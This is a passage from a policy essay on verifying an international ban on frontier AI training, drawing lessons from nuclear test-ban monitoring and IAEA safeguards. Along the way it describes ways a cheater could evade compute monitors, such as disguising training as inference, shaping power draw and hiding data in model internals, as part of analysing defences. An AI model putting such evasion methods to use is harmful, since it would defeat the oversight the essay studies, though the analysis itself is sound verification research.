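Inspectors could also check declared work by rerunning some of it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system for rival governments that distrust each other's hardware. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines and compute hashes of it. A hash is a short number computed from data, and it will almost certainly change if the data changes. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the data stays with the owner.

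Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data center, where computers belonging to each side check it against the hashes and repeat the declared computation. If the owner said an approved model had answered a certain request, running that model on that request should give the recorded answer. The facility releases only a short verdict. If any data is missing, the owner fails the check, and a different answer leads to an investigation.

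Let *s* be the share of computations that inspectors replay, and let *k* be the number of illicit computations. If they choose each computation independently and a replay always exposes a false one, each illicit computation has a chance 1 − *s* of escaping. All of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the inspectors catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

| Share replayed | Illicit computations for a 50% chance of detection | For 95% | For 99% |
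| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 70 | about 300 | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 700 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 7,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

If the replay computers have 1 percent of the data center's capacity, and a replay takes ten times as much computing as the original, inspectors can check one computation in a thousand. They would probably miss a cheater who needed only a few illicit computations, but would almost certainly catch one who needed tens of thousands. The inspectors need a good source of random numbers and a way to compare two answers, but they don't have to know what the cheater was trying to invent.

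The formula assumes that inspectors can recognize a false computation. AI chips round off numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, so an honest replay may differ slightly from the original, and a cheater could blame illicit differences on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that the owner record how many requests the chips process together each time. The other things that affect rounding, such as the hardware, the software version and the way the model is divided among chips, stay the same while a model is running. With that record, inspectors can reproduce the answer exactly, and the check becomes pass or fail. They need the same software and hardware setup as the owner, so the replay computers need every software change too.

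In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps covering only the connections between a data center and the outside world would have an initial cost below 0.01 percent of the data center's. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside is harder and would probably have to start with random samples. Cankaya aims for the whole verification system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of Plan A's hardware at 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. These figures are targets and estimates, since nobody has yet built such a system at full scale.

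Replaying the traffic doesn't reveal everything a machine has done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes its method as a way to stop people from getting the results of hidden work out, not as a direct way to stop the work. The method also doesn't restrict customers' requests, which could contain hidden messages. Power meters might reveal extra computing, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone allow a wide range of hidden work and that inspectors need further checks to narrow it. In an informal experiment, somebody used an AI to schedule a small training run so that a chip's power consumption traced the outline of a reclining man. Training could presumably be scheduled to look like inference too.

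The intelligence the replay system needs depends on the rule it enforces. Comparing an answer with an approved model's output is mechanical. Cankaya also wants the system to detect forbidden uses of approved models, such as fraud or help with weapons, and proposes putting AI agents inside the sealed facility to read the replayed material. Those agents would need broad knowledge and judgement. A ban that only restricted training new models could leave them out.

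### Limits on the size of each computation

A simpler rule would limit the size of any one computation. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes having data centers show that their work consists of small, separate pieces, each with limits on its input data, output data and computation. Inference already has this structure, because the answer to a request depends only on the approved model and the request.

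A request of a million tokens, roughly the length of several novels, takes up about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much data and correspondingly more computing. A cheater could split the run into a million pieces that each stay within the computing limit, but each piece would have to start from the run's current state. For a model with more than a trillion weights, that state takes up around 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times as much data as the request. The cheater could compress the state, but would have to shrink it by a factor of millions to match the request's size.

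A size limit also makes random replays more effective, because it forces a large training run to use many illicit computations. If the run needs a million of them, the sampling formula gives inspectors a more than 99.99 percent chance of detection even if they replay only one computation in 100,000.

Inspectors wouldn't have to see the company's code or weights. The company could run the replays on its own computers, while inspectors checked the hashes and the size of the data and set a limit on computing. This would avoid much of the risk of a rival government stealing secrets through the inspections. According to the paper, no data center could pass while carrying out a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to evade the check. Other researchers still need to test that claim by trying hard to break it. The rule is also aimed at very large runs, so a small one might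 fit within the limits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. A company could use one to prove that an answer came from an approved model without showing the model's weights. The inspector would check the proof mathematically, without having to trust the company's computers or bring in other computers.

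Such proofs take an enormous amount of computing. In another informal experiment, on very small models, proving that a model had produced one token took more than a million times as long as producing it. Sampling might still make this practical. If a company used 0.1 percent of a data center's capacity for proofs, and each proof took a million times as much computing as the step it covered, the company could prove one step in every billion. A cheater could then expect to run roughly a billion false steps before an inspector picked one.

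A cheater might hide information in the internal data that a model produces with each token, perhaps 30 kilobytes in a large recent model. Over a billion false steps, that would add up to about 30 terabytes, more than the whole state of the training run in the earlier example. Specialists also disagree about how much computation proofs for large models would need. Some think that each proof would have to cover all the text before the token, which could take thousands of times more computation, while others think that hashes of the earlier results would be enough. Simplifying a model's arithmetic reduces the computation but slightly changes the model's answers, which gives a cheater another place to hide information. Errors in the proof software can also let people prove false statements without anybody noticing.

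Replay therefore looks more practical for now. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects that governments could use narrow-purpose hardware to verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years. Plan A's supporters expect its technology to take one or two years. Both estimates assume governments pay for the work and the devices withstand serious attempts to defeat them.

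### When running a model includes training it

All these methods depend on a clear difference between using a model and improving it, which companies have already blurred. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developers adjust its weights according to how well it does. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference. Developers can also adjust only a small part of a model, which leaves much less data to send between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether their limits would stop either practice.

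The difficulty could grow if customers expect AI systems to learn from their work. A company could keep the main weights fixed and let each copy of the model store what it learns separately. The company would argue that this is inference. If the treaty permitted it, the company's models could become more capable every month even if the inspectors' instruments worked perfectly.

Inspectors could respond with stricter rules on what a model may store, how often its owner must erase that data, and what one copy may pass to another. Simple devices could enforce these rules, but people who understand how AI systems learn would have to set them and review them whenever training methods changed.

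## How nuclear test-ban monitoring works and what it shows

Nuclear test-ban monitoring uses fairly simple instruments to check for violations by some of the world's most skilled weapons scientists. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but the treaty organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network.

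### From a tremor to a bulletin

According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by February. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes the stations:

| Network | Stations | What the stations measure |
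| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | 50 | Vibrations in the ground, reported continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | The same, reported on request |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air, and at 40 stations also radioactive xenon gas |

Anyone trying to hide a nuclear test would almost certainly conduct it underground. The network can detect a 10-tonne TNT-equivalent explosion underwater anywhere in the world, and in most places it would probably detect an explosion of less than 1 tonne in the air. Underground tests are harder to detect because the rock can trap the radioactive debris, so detection depends mainly on the seismic stations.

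A good seismic station picks up tens or even hundreds of signals a day, many of them from small local events. The data center in Vienna works out which signals at different stations came from the same event, then searches for the place and time of origin that would explain when the waves reached each station. The results go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which combines the seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic data. Radionuclide analysts grade air samples from 1 to 5 by how closely they resemble the products of a nuclear explosion, and use weather models to trace the air back to its source. A few samples each year get the top grade for harmless reasons, such as emissions from reactors that make medical isotopes.

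The CTBTO does not state in its bulletin whether anybody tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgement to the member states. It can screen out events that look like earthquakes and give technical advice, and the states can add evidence from their own intelligence services. The United States has a better monitoring system than the CTBTO, but much of it is classified, which limits what American diplomats can show others.

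Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing different types of wave. An explosion pushes outward on the rock, sending out strong compression waves, while an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Depth also helps, since an event more than 10 kilometers down is unlikely to be an explosion. This work takes trained seismologists and good models of how waves travel through the local rock, but very little knowledge of how to design a bomb.

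In 2007, the primary stations had a 90 percent chance of detecting and locating an event of magnitude 3.8 anywhere in the world. For small explosions in hard rock, in regions where seismic waves travel well, the National Research Council converts magnitude to explosive yield with the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

Magnitude 3.8 therefore corresponds to about 220 tonnes of TNT. Where waves travel poorly, the same magnitude corresponds to about 560 tonnes. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) gave a general threshold of about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

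### The dispute over muffled explosions

In July and August 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to decide whether anybody could police a test ban. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), this Conference of Experts had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier. The scientists still agreed to recommend a network of 160 to 170 land-based posts, which its proposer expected to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

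Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a test ban, complained that the conference had not discussed deliberate evasion. He wrote that in a contest between the bootlegger and the police, the bootlegger has a great advantage. His worry is much the same as premise 3 of the circularity argument, which is that outwitting evaders takes strategic ability at least equal to theirs.

At Teller's suggestion, scientists at the RAND Corporation worked out how a country might hide a nuclear test in violation of a ban. An ordinary underground explosion permanently deforms the rock around it. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy turns into seismic waves. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that this method, called decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton bomb,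 twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, could then look like a 1-kiloton explosion.

Latter presented the theory at a second round of technical talks in 1959 with the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban. The Soviet scientists dismissed it as speculation, and one suggested that a large cavity might strengthen the signal. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the experts divided entirely along national lines. They disagreed even about how many earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans calculated 25,000, while the Soviets eventually calculated 3,000 from the same recordings. A more intelligent monitor would not have settled this dispute, because both sides had too little data and each suspected the other's motives.

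In March 1960, American researchers in Project Cowboy set off conventional explosives in two spherical salt cavities, 12 and 30 feet across. The results generally supported the theory but indicated a factor below 300. Richards and Zavales recount that the planners of Project Dribble expected a cavity for a 100-tonne nuclear explosion to cost $3.2 million and take a year to build. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun construction, even though they were not trying to keep the work secret.

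*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest recorded reduction in seismic signal from a cavity is a factor of 70, in a salt dome. In other rock, experts expect a factor of 20 to 40. But a cavity can also help the monitor. The National Research Council explains that radioactive gas is more likely to escape from a muffled explosion because the rock does not undergo the shock heating of an ordinary test.

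The doubts about seismology were one reason the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests. Over the next three decades, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which gave seismologists the data that the Geneva experts had lacked. The US Defense Department also increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. The early estimates were much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero.

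After these improvements, the dispute was about how large a test an evader could safely hide. In 2002, the National Research Council concluded that once the network was complete, nobody could be confident of hiding a test of more than 1 or 2 kilotons. Its 2012 study found that an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10 percent or less, even in a cavity that muffled the explosion as much as possible.

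Tests below that limit are still useful to an evader, but less so than large ones. Russia or China could use them to check computer models and modernize existing weapons. The National Research Council judged that either country would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton each before deploying a new type of strategic weapon outside the range of designs it had already tested. The completed network and American intelligence would probably detect those tests even if the country tried to muffle them.

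This history counts against premise 3 for activities that produce a strong physical signal. Seismologists could detect underground tests without matching the weapons designers' skill or guessing their plans, because every test shook the ground. But they did need help from people who could think like evaders. American weapons experts devised and published the most promising method of cheating, which allowed monitors to study its limits. The people who design a monitor need this ability to think like an evader much more than the people who run its stations.

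Evaders can also tamper with the instruments. In 1958, Western experts worried that if a suspected country staffed its own stations, it could switch a few wires to make an explosion's first upward jolt look like the downward jolt of an earthquake. The present network authenticates and encrypts its data, and its stations have devices to detect intruders.

### North Korea, and a faint signal from China

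The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. Seismologists readily located and identified the first two, although many stations were still missing. According to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017), radioactive traces were usually but not always detected after the tests, since detection depends largely on whether the underground cavity leaks or collapses. This record is good evidence that the instruments work, but weaker evidence that they would catch a test that a country tried to hide, because North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to know about them.

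An alleged Chinese test illustrates monitoring near the limit of detection. On February 6, 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. He said that China had used decoupling to hide its testing and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. The official text, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), also repeats a US assessment that Russia has conducted nuclear tests in breach of its moratorium.

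The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an ambassador's denial that cited the statement. On February 17, the CTBTO added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne threshold. The data alone were not enough to judge their cause with confidence.

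The two statements are compatible, but China was wrong if it took the first as proof of innocence. A network that can identify explosions above 500 tonnes cannot rule out one whose signal looks like that of a much smaller explosion. According to Liang, a US official put the event's magnitude at 2.75. The National Research Council's formula gives a yield of about 20 tonnes for an explosion of that magnitude without a cavity. If a cavity in rock had weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been about 400 to 800 tonnes. The American claim is therefore physically possible, but this calculation assumes that the event was an explosion and that China muffled it well.

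NORSAR, an independent Norwegian seismology foundation, said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found strong compression waves in the signal, which would fit an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them.

Inspectors might have learned much more by visiting the site soon after the event. The National Research Council thought they would be highly likely to find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tonnes if they knew the precise location and nobody obstructed them. One of the gases they would look for, argon-37, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so they would have to arrive within months. The CTBTO cannot order such an inspection until the treaty is in force, so a more intelligent monitor would still have had no legal right to visit the site. An AI ban would also need rules about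 who judges ambiguous evidence.

### Which AI work leaves a similar signal

A large training run resembles a nuclear test in some ways. Even a cleverly planned run needs some chips and electricity. The largest runs also matter most if the strongest models take the most computing, as they do now. Like the test-ban experts, negotiators could then estimate the largest run that an evader could hide and ask how dangerous a model it could produce.

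Three differences make the AI monitor's job harder. First, a bomb must release its energy in a fraction of a second, and testers can't learn the same things from a hundred 100-tonne explosions as from one 10-kiloton test. But a developer can spread a training run over time. Ignoring efficiency losses, a run that takes ten times as long needs only a tenth as many chips at once and about a tenth of the power.

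Prohibited AI training is also easier to hide among legal activity than a nuclear test is to hide among earthquakes. Seismologists can often distinguish an explosion from an earthquake from thousands of kilometers away, but from outside a data center, training looks much like running AI models for customers.

The third difference is that in AI, the danger threshold moves. The physics of nuclear weapons stays the same, and better seismometers have steadily reduced the yield an evader can hide. In AI, better algorithms reduce the computation an evader needs. If they cut it by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. The sixteen H100 chips that their treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring could perform that many operations in less than three weeks.

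Small experiments are much less like nuclear tests. A researcher trying out a new training method on a few chips uses no more power than many ordinary businesses. The result can still be important, because other people can apply a method that works to larger models. An idea on a whiteboard gives off no signal. Experience with the test ban gives no reason to think that instruments could detect this kind of work.

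Seismometers also cannot detect a bomb built without a test. According to the National Research Council, even a country with no testing experience and a modest industrial base could, with enough fissile material, confidently build a simple fission bomb without testing it. It could also obtain a tested design from another state or steal one. A test ban does little to stop a country from building its first simple bomb, so governments rely on a separate system of accounting and inspection to track uranium and plutonium.

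## How nuclear safeguards work and what they show

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, so a state has to enrich it, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks both materials in countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons. Its checks, known as safeguards, aim to detect whether a country diverts any material from peaceful use to a weapon.

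### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Each country declares its nuclear facilities, their design and the material they hold, and reports what comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's records, and the records with the material itself. The main calculation resembles stocktaking in a shop:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

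Reactor fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. In plants that process powders and liquids, every measurement has some error, so a small loss can go undetected. Suppose a plant handles 5 tonnes of plutonium a year and its annual balance is uncertain by 0.5 percent. The operator might remove 25 kilograms, enough for about three bombs by the IAEA's estimate, without causing a clear discrepancy.

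Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take random samples. The IAEA's 2001 glossary of safeguards terms gives 90 percent as a "high" probability of detection and 20 percent as a "low" one. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and the operator has replaced four with dummies, inspectors have to test 44 cans for a 90 percent chance of finding a dummy, and six for a 20 percent chance. Both figures assume the test always exposes a dummy.

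Seals and cameras reduce inspectors' work. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since inspectors last measured its contents, and cameras record whether anyone has moved fuel between visits. Laboratories analyze small samples to check the operator's statement of what the material contains.

The IAEA assumes that a state diverting nuclear material will try to hide it. Its glossary lists the likely tricks, such as falsifying shipping records, tampering with cameras, and borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors have left. Coordinated inspections at several facilities make borrowing harder. The inspectors need training and patience, but they don't have to guess which trick the operator has chosen.

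### How often inspectors visit

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. From these times, the IAEA derives timeliness goals, its targets for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The 2001 glossary gives these standard figures:

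| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium, as a pure compound | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium, as a pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

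A store holding 24 kilograms of plutonium as oxide powder (three significant quantities) would need about twelve inspections a year to meet the one-month goal. If the same plutonium were still in spent fuel, four would be enough. The IAEA can accept longer intervals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

Even with monthly inspections, a state that removed the powder the day after a visit could have metal bomb parts within three weeks, before the inspectors returned. They would then discover the loss, but perhaps too late for anyone to prevent the bomb.

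The conversion times also assume that the state has already built and tested all the other parts of the bomb and has the workshops it needs. Because of this pessimistic assumption, inspectors don't have to estimate how much progress the state's weapons designers have made.

### Iraq's undeclared program

Iraq showed that material accounting can work as intended and still miss a weapons program. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors regularly checked the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material there. But Iraq was running a large secret program at other sites, and even in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In practice, the IAEA checked what countries declared and seldom looked for anything else.

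After the war, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors much wider access. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away from a site. The trucks held parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate the two main forms of uranium. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely abandoned the method because it was inefficient. Foreign analysts had paid more attention to centrifuges, which Iraq was also developing, and overlooked a route that was already documented. This suggests that premise 1 of the circularity argument, that the monitor must recognize every route, sets a requirement that is hard to meet even if nobody invents a new route.

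Iraq had also planned to exploit the time between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. The war interrupted the work, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the safeguards in use before 1991 as a separate stage in the system's history. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a reform program begun in 1993 sought to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. One new method, environmental sampling, needed no new treaty. Inspectors wipe surfaces at places they already visit, and laboratories check the cloths for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. A few particles enriched beyond the declared level can reveal work that somebody tried to clean up.

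Other changes required states' consent. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that adopt it. The IAEA also works out the plausible ways a country could acquire bomb material, including routes that pass through secret facilities, and collects scientific papers that might hint at undeclared research. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, though this still depends on the agency having looked in the right places.

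### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's declared uranium until they lost access to it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. If all of the estimated stock was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

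Inspectors already lacked other information. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors had not visited its centrifuge workshops since. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked them on June 22. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but the IAEA (2025) was still trying to restore full access in November, when Iran declared the agreement terminated.

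In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Iran did not let inspectors in, and new American and Israeli attacks began on February 28. By June, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared.

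A diplomatic solution failed during the summer. In June, the two presidents signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's version of the IAEA's report of November 13, 2026. Donald Trump declared the memorandum finished on July 8. In September, the Board of Governors referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

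In the November report, the IAEA still could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not mean that Iran had diverted any. Seventeen months had passed since the first attacks, while the IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month.

Less than a week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Later that month, Iran's nuclear chief replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

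Inspectors who regain access may not recover what they knew about Iran's uranium. Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains that they have lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. They would have to find and measure the uranium again. If some were missing, Iran could say that the bombing had buried or scattered it, and inspectors might have no quick way to check.

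An AI treaty could have the same problem. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center perfectly and still lose track of them within days of being shut out. If governments enforced a ban by bombing data centers, an attack might also end inspections and leave the surviving chips unaccounted for. Skilled analysts could learn something from satellite images and intercepted messages, but they couldn't read the serial numbers on chips inside a closed building.

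### Whether inspectors need to know how to build a bomb

Inspectors can weigh plutonium without knowing how to make it explode. The tables they use contain some weapons knowledge, since specialists had to work out how little plutonium a bomb needs and how quickly a skilled team could shape it. But they only had to do this once. The 2001 and 2022 glossaries give the same significant quantities and conversion times.

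Judging documents about weapons design takes much more expertise. In September 1991, inspectors in Baghdad found papers about Iraq's work on an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze its core. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days when they refused to give the papers back. The IAEA's team in Iraq included weapons specialists from nuclear-armed countries, who could tell what the Iraqi designers had understood and what problems they still had to solve.

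The IAEA also brought in weapons experts for South Africa, which revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs. Inspectors could compare the amount of enriched uranium with the production records. The weapons experts helped judge whether the surviving equipment and the officials' accounts of the program made sense.

Iran's case depended more on interpretation, and the IAEA could not have judged it from material accounting alone. Over several years, the agency examined documents and intelligence about possible Iranian work on detonators, explosives and warheads. Many of these activities also have ordinary military or industrial uses. In December 2015, it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and had done some further work until 2009. The effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring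 certain skills.

The NPT forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, which would make it hard for the IAEA to train its whole international staff in bomb design. By borrowing specialists, the IAEA could leave the most sensitive work to people who already had the knowledge and were still bound by their own countries' secrecy rules. Inspectors also restricted access to documents. When they found that Iran had a paper on casting and machining uranium metal into hemispheres, which could serve as bomb parts, they placed it under seal in Iran. The IAEA did not receive a copy until 2007.

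These cases partly support premise 2 of the circularity argument, that recognizing a new route requires the ability to do frontier research. Some documents made sense only to people who could have worked on a bomb. But human specialists had that ability, and a few of them could serve a much larger inspectorate. Their presence did not make the IAEA a nuclear power, because it had no bomb material and no weapons factory.

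Human reviewers of AI research could work in a similar way, because an expert in training methods can't build AGI without chips. An AI reviewer is harder to confine, since anyone who stole its weights could use it for the same research.

The precedent is also weaker for AGI because fission bombs had existed since 1945, so the specialists in Iraq knew what a finished bomb looked like and which problems its designers had to solve. Nobody has built AGI, so no government can lend an inspectorate people who have built it.

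### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Mauricio Baker drew a fairly hopeful conclusion from nuclear verification in his 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He thought that, with preparation, verifying AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips could be no harder than the verification that nuclear arms control had managed. Governments would need secure ways to inspect the hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an initial system early, so they could quickly close its gaps if they later agreed on stricter rules.

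*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies the methods of material accounting more directly. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The owners would also do "compute accounting", recording what the chips do so that inspectors can check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to spread one run over many small sites.

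Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder. They have serial numbers, and no chip disappears into a measurement error. Their working hours are another matter. The MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 operations can serve as a rough equivalent of a significant quantity. At half speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, so reaching the limit takes

10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 560,000 chip-hours.

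Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s, could do that in about half an hour if all its chips worked on the run efficiently. The run would use only about 0.07 percent of its chip-hours for a month. Monthly visits alone would therefore be far too slow, and the accounts would have to be much more precise than those of the plutonium plant in the earlier example. Instruments that work continuously, such as traffic limits, would have to cover the time between visits. But missing a single run of this size would be less serious than missing a bomb's worth of plutonium, because the treaty deliberately sets its limit below the size of some existing models.

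Nuclear safeguards are a poor comparison for monitoring small AI experiments. The IAEA can tolerate losing track of a few grams of plutonium because a few grams don't make a bomb. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. AI research also leaves nothing like the particles that environmental sampling detects.

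Dual use is a problem in both fields, but a much bigger one in AI. Ordinary power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which a state must enrich much further to make a bomb, while a chip can be switched from serving customers to training without any physical change.

The biggest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. If somebody takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the store is 8 kilograms short, but if they copy a model's weights, an inventory would show nothing missing. Once a dangerous model exists, counting chips can limit how many copies run on declared machines, but it can't show how many copies people have made. A small enough model could run on consumer hardware that inspectors don't count.

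The IAEA has also been able to keep the same significant quantities for decades, while an AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its limits as algorithms improved.

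## Whether recognizing dangerous research requires the ability to do it

Reviewers enforcing a ban on AGI would have no finished example to guide them, unlike the weapons specialists in Iraq. According to premise 2 of the circularity argument, they could recognize a new route to AGI only if they could do frontier AI research themselves.

Premise 2 is more plausible for some parts of a reviewer's job than for others. The easiest part is checking research against a list of known dangerous methods, such as ways of training one model on scattered hardware. Rice's theorem rules out software that does this correctly for every program, but a reviewer can refuse any code too obscure to follow. A good programmer could do much of this checking without being able to invent any of the methods.

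Noticing that a method is new and that it matters for AGI is harder, because the reviewer has to know what the field has already tried and understand what the method changes. The hardest task is predicting what a new idea will lead to once other people have improved it, combined it with other ideas and applied it to much larger models.

### Checking an answer and finding one

People can often check an answer that they could never have found. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions are quick to check NP problems, and most believe that many of them cannot be solved quickly. If finding a route to AGI were a problem of this kind, a reviewer could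 confirm a route that only a much more capable researcher could find.

Interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, let a verifier with little computing power test claims by a much more powerful prover. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures and aren't just two drawings of the same network. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles the labels on its dots, and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the copy contains no clue, so the prover can only guess and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. The verifier only has to shuffle labels and check the answers.

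Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. His examples include sports, smartphones and academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. When the conference gave the same papers to two committees, the committees still agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time.

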